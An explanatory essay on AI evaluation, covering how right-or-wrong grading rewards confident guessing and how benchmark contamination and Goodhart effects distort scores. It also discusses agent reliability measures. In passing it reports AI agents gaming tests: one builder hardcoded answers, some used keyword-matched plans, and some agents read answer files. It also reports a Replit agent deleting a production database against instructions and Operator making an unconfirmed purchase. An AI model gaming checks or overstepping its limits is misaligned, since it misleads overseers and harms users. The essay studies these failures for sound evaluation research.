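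Researchers also disagree about what this kind of training changes. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence on both sides. When experimenters give the original model as many attempts as the trained one, the gap between them often shrinks, which suggests that training mostly makes a model pick good answers it could already produce. Other researchers, using longer training and different rewards, report solutions that repeated sampling from the original model did not reach. If the first interpretation is right, part of what looks like new capability is better reliability.

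### Why right-or-wrong grading makes guessing pay

Scoring can influence a model's behaviour even when nobody intends it to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make this argument about hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* article written mostly by OpenAI researchers.

Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns pretraining rather than tests. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They prove that the model's rate of false statements will be at least roughly twice the error rate on a related, easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that would help a model do this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there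 exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a false statement. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, but no chance if it admits that it doesn't know.

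A penalty for errors removes this advantage. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, and abstaining still scores 0, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero when *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so a model that wants the highest expected score should answer only if

*p* > *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

When a model is 60% confident in an answer and there is no penalty for being wrong, the confidence threshold *t* is 0, and answering scores 0.6 on average, compared with 0 for abstaining. With a penalty of *L* = 3, *t* rises to 0.75 and answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain, even though its knowledge of the question is the same.

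An examiner can get the same effect by rewarding abstention instead of punishing errors. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75, the 60% guess earns 0.6 on average, which is less than abstaining earns. The shop that passed doubtful refunds to staff also based its threshold on the cost of mistakes, but applied it outside the model. Kalai and colleagues want the scoring of the tests that developers compete on to reflect how serious mistakes are.

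To find out how common right-or-wrong grading is, they examined ten evaluations on four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025, including SWE-bench, the graduate-level science test GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. Nine gave essentially no credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real users, gave a little. But its grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 points out of 10 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a fabricated answer could score higher than an honest "I don't know".

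Results from two OpenAI models show how much such grading can hide. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without mentioning how they would score the answers.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
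| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In ordinary conditions, o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 8% of the credit for a correct one. OpenAI's 2025 figures for what appear to be the same two models differ somewhat, with a 52% abstention rate for the newer one, but show the same pattern.

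GPT-5-mini's abstentions were mostly sensible. Telling it to guess cut the share of questions it left unanswered by 61.7 percentage points but raised the share it got right by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, it got about 9% of the newly answered questions right, compared with 43% of those it answered without being told to guess.

### Telling the model how it will be scored

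A penalty that appears only in the grading gives a model no information about how cautious to be on a particular question. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question itself. The rule might be that a wrong answer loses three points, or that abstaining receives 75% of full credit. If there is no penalty, the instruction is to make a best guess.

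They tested how the rule affects the case for adopting a simple safeguard against hallucination. A model answers a question twice, independently, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and otherwise the system abstains. They ran the test in February 2026 on four leading models of the time. Each cell below gives the mean score without the safeguard, then with it.

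| Model | Rule unstated, *L* = 0 | Rule unstated, *L* = 1 | Rule stated, *L* = 0 | Rule stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

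In the first column, the safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy has a reason to leave it out. Yet it removed many errors. Grok 4's error rate, which is the difference between the first two columns, fell from 47% to 15%. When errors lose a point, the safeguard raises every score, whether or not the prompt states the penalty. Stating the rule helps when there is no penalty, because the system can then stop abstaining and compete on accuracy too. In that case, though, the safeguard is a different procedure, since the model picks the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agree.

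With penalties of 3 and 9, the safeguard again improved all four models' scores. Without it, all four scored below zero, so a system that refused every question would have scored higher.

The experiment shows that a scoring rule can determine whether a useful technique looks like an improvement or a setback. It doesn't show that any model knew more, since the weights were the same throughout. It also didn't involve training a model under the new rule or observing a developer choosing what to ship, so Kalai and colleagues infer those effects from the incentives. They concede that leaving the rule out has an advantage, because real users seldom tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers.

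Stating the rule also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the proposal on 12 versions of four small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, models sometimes declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which cannot happen if a model applies the rule consistently. The models hardly responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct.

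The four leading models did abstain more as the threshold rose, so Moon's result may reflect the size of the models. The result still matters for evaluators because a model that often abstains under a penalty may be responding to the odds or to the word "abstain". Comparing its abstention rate at several thresholds can show which.

### Have developers changed how they score?

Some developers and benchmarks now report scores that penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite the system card (technical report) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a net score that adds 1 for each correct answer and subtracts 1 for each wrong one. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, applies a similar rule on a scale from −100 to 100. When it appeared in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8, and only three models had more right answers than wrong ones. Stanford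 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual survey, now includes the benchmark among the measures of factuality in its chapter on responsible AI.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67, even though the October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy. Its accuracy is 79%, which implies that it got about 12% of the questions wrong and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. So when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Because a wrong answer loses only one point, answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% confident, and a model that knows enough can rank first without being especially cautious. The newer models also know more than those of 2025, so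 we can't tell from the rise how much of it is due to developers aiming at the new score.

Other tests have begun to penalize errors. On one legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion. But OpenAI has argued that separate tests of uncertainty can't outweigh the hundreds that reward guessing, and that the main scoreboards have to change. Public reports of net scores don't show whether the main scoreboards have changed or what rewards developers use in training.

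Training rewards may matter more than leaderboards. Tu and colleagues compare DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a version trained with reinforcement learning to reason better. On a set of factual questions, V3 left 480 unattempted and R1 left 81. Accuracy on the questions that both attempted rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, so R1 was more accurate as well as answering more often. The result was worse for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose unattempted questions fell from 2,492 to 63 while accuracy on the questions both versions attempted stayed at about 17%. Right-or-wrong rewards can't be the only cause, because another version of the Qwen model, trained to imitate worked answers, left only 76 questions unattempted.

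### When the test becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes how a measure becomes less informative once people start aiming for it. A little arithmetic explains part of the effect. Suppose a candidate's score is *Q* + *G*, where *Q* is the quality that the tester cares about and *G* is everything else that raises the score, such as luck or a shortcut. If the two vary independently and follow normal distributions, a candidate that scores 10 points above average is better in quality by, on average,

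10 × Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*G*))

With equal variances, that's 5 points. A developer who works to raise the score makes this worse, because shortcuts are often easier to find than ways to improve quality, and *G* then grows faster than *Q*.

Aiming for the score does no harm when the score is the whole goal. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones. Each search has to solve only one problem, so the solution can't fail on an unseen case. A product test is different because its few hundred tasks stand in for everything customers will ask later.

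In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared performance on visible and unseen cases. They asked AI coding agents to build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs or repairing software. For each job, the builder received written requirements and two example cases. It could submit its work, see its score on the examples and try again. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six cases the builder had never seen.

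In 11 of the 50 runs in which a builder made an agent from scratch, the agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50, so a high score on the examples didn't identify the better agents. One builder had written the answers to its two examples into the code.

Goodhart's law does not explain all of that collapse. Wang and colleagues chose the unseen cases to cover requirements that the two examples left out, and many of the agents crashed or ran out of time. Another part of the study gives a cleaner comparison because the visible and unseen tasks came from the same pool. In it, builders tried to improve an existing agent on one of five established benchmarks. The selected versions gained 13.1 points on the visible tasks and 1.8 on the unseen ones, so about a seventh of the improvement carried over.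 Some of the lost gain comes from the selection effect that inflates the best of ten scores, because the researchers kept the version with the highest visible score.

Two builders on PinchBench, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, wrote code that looked for keywords in a task and applied a prepared plan for the matching category. One gained 59.4 points on the visible tasks and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones. The other gained 8.1 and lost 15.2.

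Visible examples can still be useful. In a smaller experiment on PDF translation, agents built without examples scored zero, while those built with two averaged 34.3. Four examples did no better than two on this task, and did worse on a second task, making presentations. Each condition had only three runs, so the decline may be due to chance.

These builders all wrote instructions and code around a model without changing its weights, as a shop does when it adjusts its refund agent. A shop that rewrites the agent's instructions until the agent passes the same 200 messages will have the same problem, and needs to test the agent on separate messages that nobody used for the rewriting.

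### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers enter a model's training data. It can make a test less reliable even when nobody is aiming for a high score, because many benchmarks are public and developers train on text from the web. A contaminated model may recall the answer to a test question, whereas it would have to work out the answer to a customer's new question. Tu and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving models only part of a test question. They report that several well-known gains from reinforcement learning shrank or disappeared once they excluded contaminated tests and matched the number of attempts, the prompts and the versions of the data.

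A lower score on a newer test is limited evidence of contamination, because the tests may differ in other ways. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that most top models of 2025 passed 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the original, while the best two managed about 23% on the new benchmark. Scale AI had also made the tasks harder, so the drop combines the effect of difficulty with any effect of memorization. On private commercial code, GPT-5 fell further, from 23.1% to 14.9%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 17.8%. Private code may be unfamiliar to a model in style and structure, which would lower the score even if no model had seen the public tasks.

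Better evidence comes from comparing similar public and private questions. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models when it revised its benchmark in October 2026. Scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and the average score on the public questions was 0.2 points lower. Widespread memorisation would have raised the public scores. One or two models could still have trained on the public questions without noticeably changing the average.

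Test makers can also write tasks that have no existing public solution. According to Epoch AI, the 113 programming tasks in Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark are new, and their solutions were never added to the public projects they concern. Such precautions protect a test for a while, but developers who see its scores can still choose models and settings that do well on it.

### Raising the score of an unchanged model

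Elicitation means getting a model to use abilities it already has, through better instructions, tools or settings. A tester may do it to find out what a model can do, and a company may do it to improve its product. A sentence telling the model to guess raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 16.0% to 21.8% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 37% to 46%, although neither model learned any new facts.

Software around the model can make a larger difference. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites GPT-4's original score of about 1.7% on SWE-bench, when a search tool selected the relevant code for it. SWE-agent, which gave the model a structured interface for opening files and running commands, raised the score to about 12.5%. That result used GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, so the interface may not explain the whole increase.

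Wang and colleagues also tried the same models in different harnesses, the software through which a model reads files, runs tools and keeps track of its work. GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 on PDF translation in one harness and 42.8 in another. Each result came from a single run, and repeated runs of one model in one harness can differ just as much. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts at the same job. GPT-5.5 scored zero on a second task, controlling a desktop computer, in the harness where it had done better on PDFs.

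A benchmark score describes a model in a particular setup. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of how coding agents work internally, avoids benchmark comparisons because scores combine the effects of the model's ability, the design of the surrounding software, the prompts, and incidental limits on steps and spending. A low score doesn't prove that the model is incapable, because it might succeed with a better setup.

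Elicitation helps users only if it reaches the product. A laboratory that tests a model with carefully tuned tools but sells it without them learns about the model's capability without improving what its customers get. If the company ships the tuned version, they get a better system with the same weights. Some elicitation also costs more to run, as Claude Code's higher reasoning setting did.

### Can better evaluation stay separate from better capability?

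A single well-controlled comparison can measure a model without changing it. When Anthropic removed one line from Claude Code's instructions, it held the model fixed, so a more capable model could not explain any difference in the results. Over a longer period, measuring a model and changing it tend to become hard to separate. Suppose a shop discovers that its agent mishandles gift cards. The shop sends those requests to staff, which helps its customers at once, and passes the failed cases to the developer, who trains the next model on them. A year later the agent handles gift cards well, but the old cases are no longer a fair test because the new model has seen them.

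Better evaluations may be especially likely to become training rewards. A test that is objective, quick, easy to run at scale and faithful to real quality meets Wei's conditions, which makes it attractive as a reward. Slow expert judgement is less likely to be used this way because it costs too much to repeat thousands of times, but the same cost makes it a poor way to check every weekly change to a product.

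Checking whether weights changed is also an unreliable way to tell measuring a model from changing it. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) applied one scoring rule, equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' penalty, in two ways. In one, it was the reward for retraining the model Qwen3-14B to answer or abstain. In the other, the answering model stayed fixed, and a separately trained copy learned from 8,000 graded answers which answers to release. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for a filter based on the original model's confidence, and the error rate among released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the selector still scored worse than a system that always abstained.

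Training the selector changed weights but added no new answers, because every answer came from the original model. Users got more answers and fewer mistakes from the same knowledge, which is the kind of improvement promised in the proposal. The system became more capable if capability is defined by the weights of the whole system, but not if it is defined by what the system can answer when it has to try every question.

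By that second standard, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are close. When they had to guess, o4-mini got 20.2% of the SimpleQA questions right and GPT-5-mini got 21.8%. When they didn't have to guess, o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini 20.8%. Evidently, a product can become much more dependable on questions like these while its factual knowledge hardly improves. The comparison doesn't establish that better evaluation caused the difference, since OpenAI changed much else between the two models.

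To establish that, developers would have to train the same model twice, with the same data and computing power, and change only the scoring rule. Terven and colleagues ran a small version, in which the reward either followed the threshold stated in each question or used a fixed penalty throughout. Neither that change nor the others they made to the retraining produced consistent gains. Each run used only 504 questions, so a laboratory with a much larger budget might get a different result.

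## What does an accuracy score leave out?

Suppose a shop tests two refund agents, and each has an accuracy of 80%. Agent A always succeeds on the same 80% of requests and always fails on the rest. Agent B has an 80% chance of succeeding on every request, so it can fail on one that it got right a minute ago.

The difference appears when the shop repeats the test. pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts at a task, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If a task has a success rate of *p* and the attempts are independent,

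pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 32.8% |

A customer with a single request has the same chance of a correct refund from either agent. As with the gift-card refunds, the shop can send agent A's failures to staff once it recognises them. Agent B fails unpredictably, but repetition can reduce its errors. If the shop has agent B prepare each refund five times and pays the amount that at least three attempts agree on, the customer gets the right sum at least 94% of the time, while agent A would stay at 80%. Five attempts cost more than one, and the method works only if the shop compares them before any money moves.

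### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure several properties that an accuracy score leaves out. They looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and industrial process control judge whether a system is dependable, and found four recurring concerns:

- Consistency: the system behaves the same way each time under the same conditions. Reactor protection systems must respond identically whenever conditions call for a shutdown.
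- Robustness: the system keeps working when conditions change. Aircraft equipment has to pass tests at extreme temperatures and under vibration.
- Predictability: people can tell when the system is likely to fail. Nuclear engineers model thousands of possible failures and estimate the probability of each.
- Safety: failures do limited harm. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

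Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this for AI agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it isn't always clear what counts as a failure. Nobody has a fixed list of the requests an agent will receive, and the software around it keeps changing. Rabanser and colleagues offer their measures as a working substitute until researchers settle these questions.

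### How the tests worked

The final version of the paper covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. As of late November 2026, the team had added no newer models to its online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions, each with one correct answer, that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, a simulated airline customer asks the agent to change a booking or issue a refund. The agent succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the expected state. The main results use 26 of the 50 airline tasks.

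The team ran tasks repeatedly without changing anything, and then varied the conditions:

- GPT-4o reworded each request five times, adding the typos and abbreviations of ordinary users.
- A program made some of the agent's tools fail, for example by timing out.
- Another program changed formats and names, such as writing "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00".
- After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100.
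- GPT-4o read the records of each task, looked for broken rules and graded the harm.

Where possible, Rabanser and colleagues also set the models to always choose the most probable next word. They acknowledge that this could overstate the reliability of products that use a more random setting.

Two details make the robustness scores harder to interpret. The team reports a fault rate of 20%, but in the published pseudocode the test program retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) reach the agent as faults. Some rewordings also change the question. One original asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewording mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which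 city is meant.

### An error in the consistency formula

The preprint of February 2026 measured outcome consistency, meaning how often repeated attempts at a task have the same result, with a formula that did not work as intended. For a task with observed success rate *p̂* over *K* runs, the score was

1 − *s*² / (*p̂*(1 − *p̂*))

where *s*² is the sample variance, which divides by *K* − 1. For results that are all 0 or 1, *s*² always equals *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) × *K* / (*K* − 1). The fraction is therefore *K* / (*K* − 1) whatever the success rate, which is 1.25 for five runs. Every task with mixed results came out at −0.25, and the team's software raised that to 0. Tasks whose runs all agreed scored 1. The average was simply the share of tasks on which every run had the same result.

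Four readers independently reported the mistake, and the final version uses (2*p̂* − 1)² instead.

| Successes in five runs | Preprint score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

According to the dashboard, the problem is the division by *K* − 1. But dividing by *K* would not have been enough, because the fraction would then equal 1 and mixed tasks would still score 0. The corrected formula works because it also compares the variance with ¼, the largest value possible for any pass-or-fail task, instead of with *p̂*(1 − *p̂*).

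The share of unanimous tasks is still useful and is easier to explain than the corrected measure that replaced it, but scores from the two measures are not comparable. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The dashboard's averages now run from 0.55 to 0.87, and some of that rise comes from the new formula. With five runs, agent A would score 1 on the corrected measure and agent B about 0.49.

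### Results for consistency and robustness

Agents that can solve a task often succeed in some runs and fail in others. The dashboard's *GPT-5.5* page gives an accuracy of 79.5% on τ-bench, which fits 62 successes in 78 attempts. That would mean three runs of each of the 26 tasks, although the paper describes five runs per task. If so, the outcome consistency score of 0.829 implies that 21 tasks had the same result in every run. GPT-5.5 would then have solved 88% to 92% of the tasks at least once and 69% to 73% all three times.

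Rabanser and colleagues also compared the steps that agents took. Across repeated runs, agents chose similar types of action but varied the order. Order matters if, for example, an agent charges a customer before checking that the item is in stock and is then interrupted. On the dashboard, scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. Some of that gap comes from the formulas, because two runs that use different actions can't match in order either, so the score for order can never exceed the score for the mix.

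Resource use also varied, especially on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistency. That score corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the average.

The robustness score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the request lowered scores more, to averages between 0.76 and 0.96. On the *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the agent with the highest overall reliability kept only 77% of its accuracy after rewording. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical faults better than casual rewording. This may be partly because few faults reached the agents.

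Rewording did less harm on τ-bench, perhaps because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, whereas an agent that slightly misreads an open-ended question may start the wrong web search and build on the mistake.

### Results for predictability and safety

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate. Rabanser and colleagues sort an agent's attempts into groups by confidence and compute

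calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*_b / *N*) · |*ȳ*_b − *c̄*_b|

where *n*_b is the number of attempts in group *b*, *N* is the total, *ȳ*_b is the group's success rate and *c̄*_b is its average confidence. Discrimination is how well the confidence scores separate successes from failures, which the team measures with AUROC. The Brier score reflects both properties. If *c*_i is the confidence on attempt *i* and *y*_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then over *T* attempts

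Brier score = 1 − (1/*T*) Σ (*c*_i − *y*_i)²

If agent A reports 80% confidence on every request, its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is 0.84, but its discrimination is 0.5, no better than guessing. If it instead reports 100% on the requests it can handle and 0% on the others, all three scores are 1.

Recent models are better calibrated, and Claude models do particularly well. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but has mostly stagnated or worsened on GAIA. The most accurate of the 15 agents on GAIA, with 79.2% accuracy, had the lowest discrimination, 0.57. An agent with 33.2% accuracy had a discrimination of 0.80. A strong agent's remaining mistakes may be the subtle ones, which would be harder for it to spot.

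On τ-bench, discarding the answers that agents reported low confidence in hardly raised accuracy for most of them. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest gain. A shop that used other agents' self-reported confidence to choose which refunds a human should review would do little better than if it chose them at random. Other confidence signals might work better, but the test used self-reports because ordinary customers usually can't see the models' internal probabilities.

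For safety, the team combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm the violations do:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Each rule violation is weighted by severity, with 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its τ-bench runs, and those violations had an average severity weight of 0.6, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96. The newest models broke fewer rules than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

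The score was high, at 0.96, but the violations behind it averaged worse than medium severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. That score is the mean of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. An outside review on PREreview, a site for preprint reviews, objects that equal weights won't suit every use and that the AI judge of harm may be unreliable. The weights matter a lot for a refund agent. Outcome consistency accounts for only a ninth of the overall score, so replacing agent A with agent B would lower that score by about 0.06.

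### Errors in the test

The 26 airline tasks are what remained of τ-bench's 50 after another team, Cuadron and colleagues, found faults in 24 of them. Some of the faulty tasks had wrong answer keys, and others had ambiguous instructions or contradictory policies. Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on the full set with their results on the verified tasks. The dashboard gives these scores for *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, which is GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting:

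| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 verified tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.6% | 67.7% |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Outcome consistency (preprint formula) | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Safety | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The same 13 agents averaged 44% accuracy for the full set on the *Benchmark* page and 62% on the page *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

A wrong answer key makes an agent look less accurate and overconfident. If an agent correctly cancels a booking and reports 95% confidence, but the key lists refusal as the correct response, the test records a confident failure. A company that relied on the full set would have underestimated how much trust these agents warranted, and might have kept a useful product from its customers. Consistency improved less reliably than calibration, which makes sense because a wrong key marks the same correct action as a failure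 every time.

The size of the error is uncertain because the team removed the faulty tasks instead of correcting them. The agents averaged about 25% on the 24 removed tasks, and some of those failures were probably genuine. The remaining tasks may also be easier. Safety scores also rose, but GPT-4o judged safety by reading the records against a list of rules, so a wrong answer key alone shouldn't have lowered the original score. Some of the improvement in safety must come from the choice of tasks, clearer instructions or chance. Re-marking the same 50 tasks with corrected keys would separate these effects.

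Other faults made agents look better than they were. While preparing the final version, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in several ways. The folder that held each question also contained a file with the correct answer, and some agents went to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team removed the answers from the file and blocked the common copies. The audit also found a fault that lowered scores, a missing software component that made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. In December 2025, the Princeton group that runs the dashboard also withdrew one τ-bench agent from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the worked examples in its instructions included test tasks.

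### Would these measures have prevented known failures?

Rabanser and colleagues apply their measures to three incidents. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Earlier that year, a *Washington Post* columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought some for $31.43 without requesting the required confirmation. In 2024, a New York City chatbot for businesses gave illegal advice, and ten journalists who asked it the same question got different wrong answers.

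The paper concludes that systematic testing could have found each weakness before release. It links the Replit deletion to harm severity and robustness to rewording, the Operator purchase to rule-following and consistency of steps, and the chatbot's advice to calibration and consistency of outcomes.

Some of these matches are convincing. For example, asking a shopping agent to find a product and then checking whether it bought anything is an easy test that directly addresses the Operator failure. Other matches don't fit the formulas. Outcome consistency compares only whether answers succeed or fail, so ten different wrong answers get a perfect score of 1. Ordinary accuracy would have revealed the chatbot's failures. Similarly, an agent that skipped the confirmation every time could have perfectly consistent steps. The rewording score compares success rates, so it would reflect the Replit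 deletion only if the test included a database that the agent could delete and counted the deletion as a failure.

All three incidents happened before the study began, and nobody had scored the products with these measures before they failed. With twelve measures available, an analyst can find one or two that seem to fit almost any failure afterwards. The team settled on its list of measures before running its experiments, which prevented it from choosing measures that would show slow progress, but this doesn't help with incidents that everyone already knew about.

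A useful warning also has to distinguish products that will cause harm from those that won't. On the full τ-bench set, each of the 13 agents broke a rule in at least 5% of its runs. A threshold strict enough to stop the Replit agent might have stopped all of them. Stopping an agent with access to a live database could still be right, but the warning would then be based on the general state of the technology rather than anything specific to Replit's product.

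Tests can also miss rare failures. If an agent deletes a database in one of every 1,000 sessions, running 26 tasks five times each, for 130 runs in total, has only a 12% chance of including a deletion. To test the paper's claim fairly, researchers would need to set thresholds in advance, score a range of products before launch, and later compare incidents between the products that passed and those that failed.

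### Is reliability independent of capability?

Rabanser and colleagues say that "all four dimensions are independent of raw capability". This is true of the concepts, since agents A and B have the same accuracy and differ in consistency, but the scores are less independent.

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly but scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, the same as three agents with accuracies of 68.5%, 73.3% and 79.2%. On 19 τ-bench tasks, it got the same result in all three runs, and it failed at least 16 of those tasks. The paper reports that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones and suggests this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Consistent failure by the smaller models probably explains part of the pattern.

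High accuracy also limits how low the consistency score can go. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency under the corrected formula is at least (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. The preprint's formula was meant to prevent this by comparing each task's variance with the maximum possible at that task's success rate, but the correction removed that adjustment.

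Predictability depends on accuracy too. An agent that reports 100% confidence on everything has a Brier-based predictability score equal to its accuracy. If it becomes more accurate, that score rises equally, even though its confidence still carries no information. This matters on τ-bench, where the paper finds all the agents severely overconfident.

Across the dashboard's 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, or 0.76 on GAIA alone. The dashboard's main finding is that reliability has improved only slightly while accuracy has climbed steadily, but the two scales are hard to compare. Claude 3 Haiku, with 16.7% accuracy, already scores 0.69 for reliability because its robustness is high. The top-ranked agent's error rate is 70% lower than Claude 3 Haiku's, and the gap between its reliability score and a perfect 1 is 58% smaller. From GPT-5.2 without extended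 reasoning to GPT-5.5, the error rate on τ-bench fell by 48% and the reliability gap by about 42%, but these figures are too close to tell apart with only 26 tasks. On GAIA, by contrast, the team reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but say that current agents are far from perfect. In their post, they estimate that accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering for agents that act alone in high-stakes work. Even then, an average would not show whether the remaining failures were misspelled names or deleted databases.

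Comparing agents of similar accuracy best shows what the additional measures add. Three agents on the dashboard have accuracies between 49.9% and 52.8%, and their reliability scores are 0.77, 0.80 and 0.73. The differences are larger on individual measures. The three most accurate agents have accuracies of 79.0%, 79.1% and 80.0%, but their discrimination scores are 0.66, 0.65 and 0.54. A shop that chose the third for its extra point of accuracy would get an agent whose confidence barely helps staff decide which refunds to check.

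## How well do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

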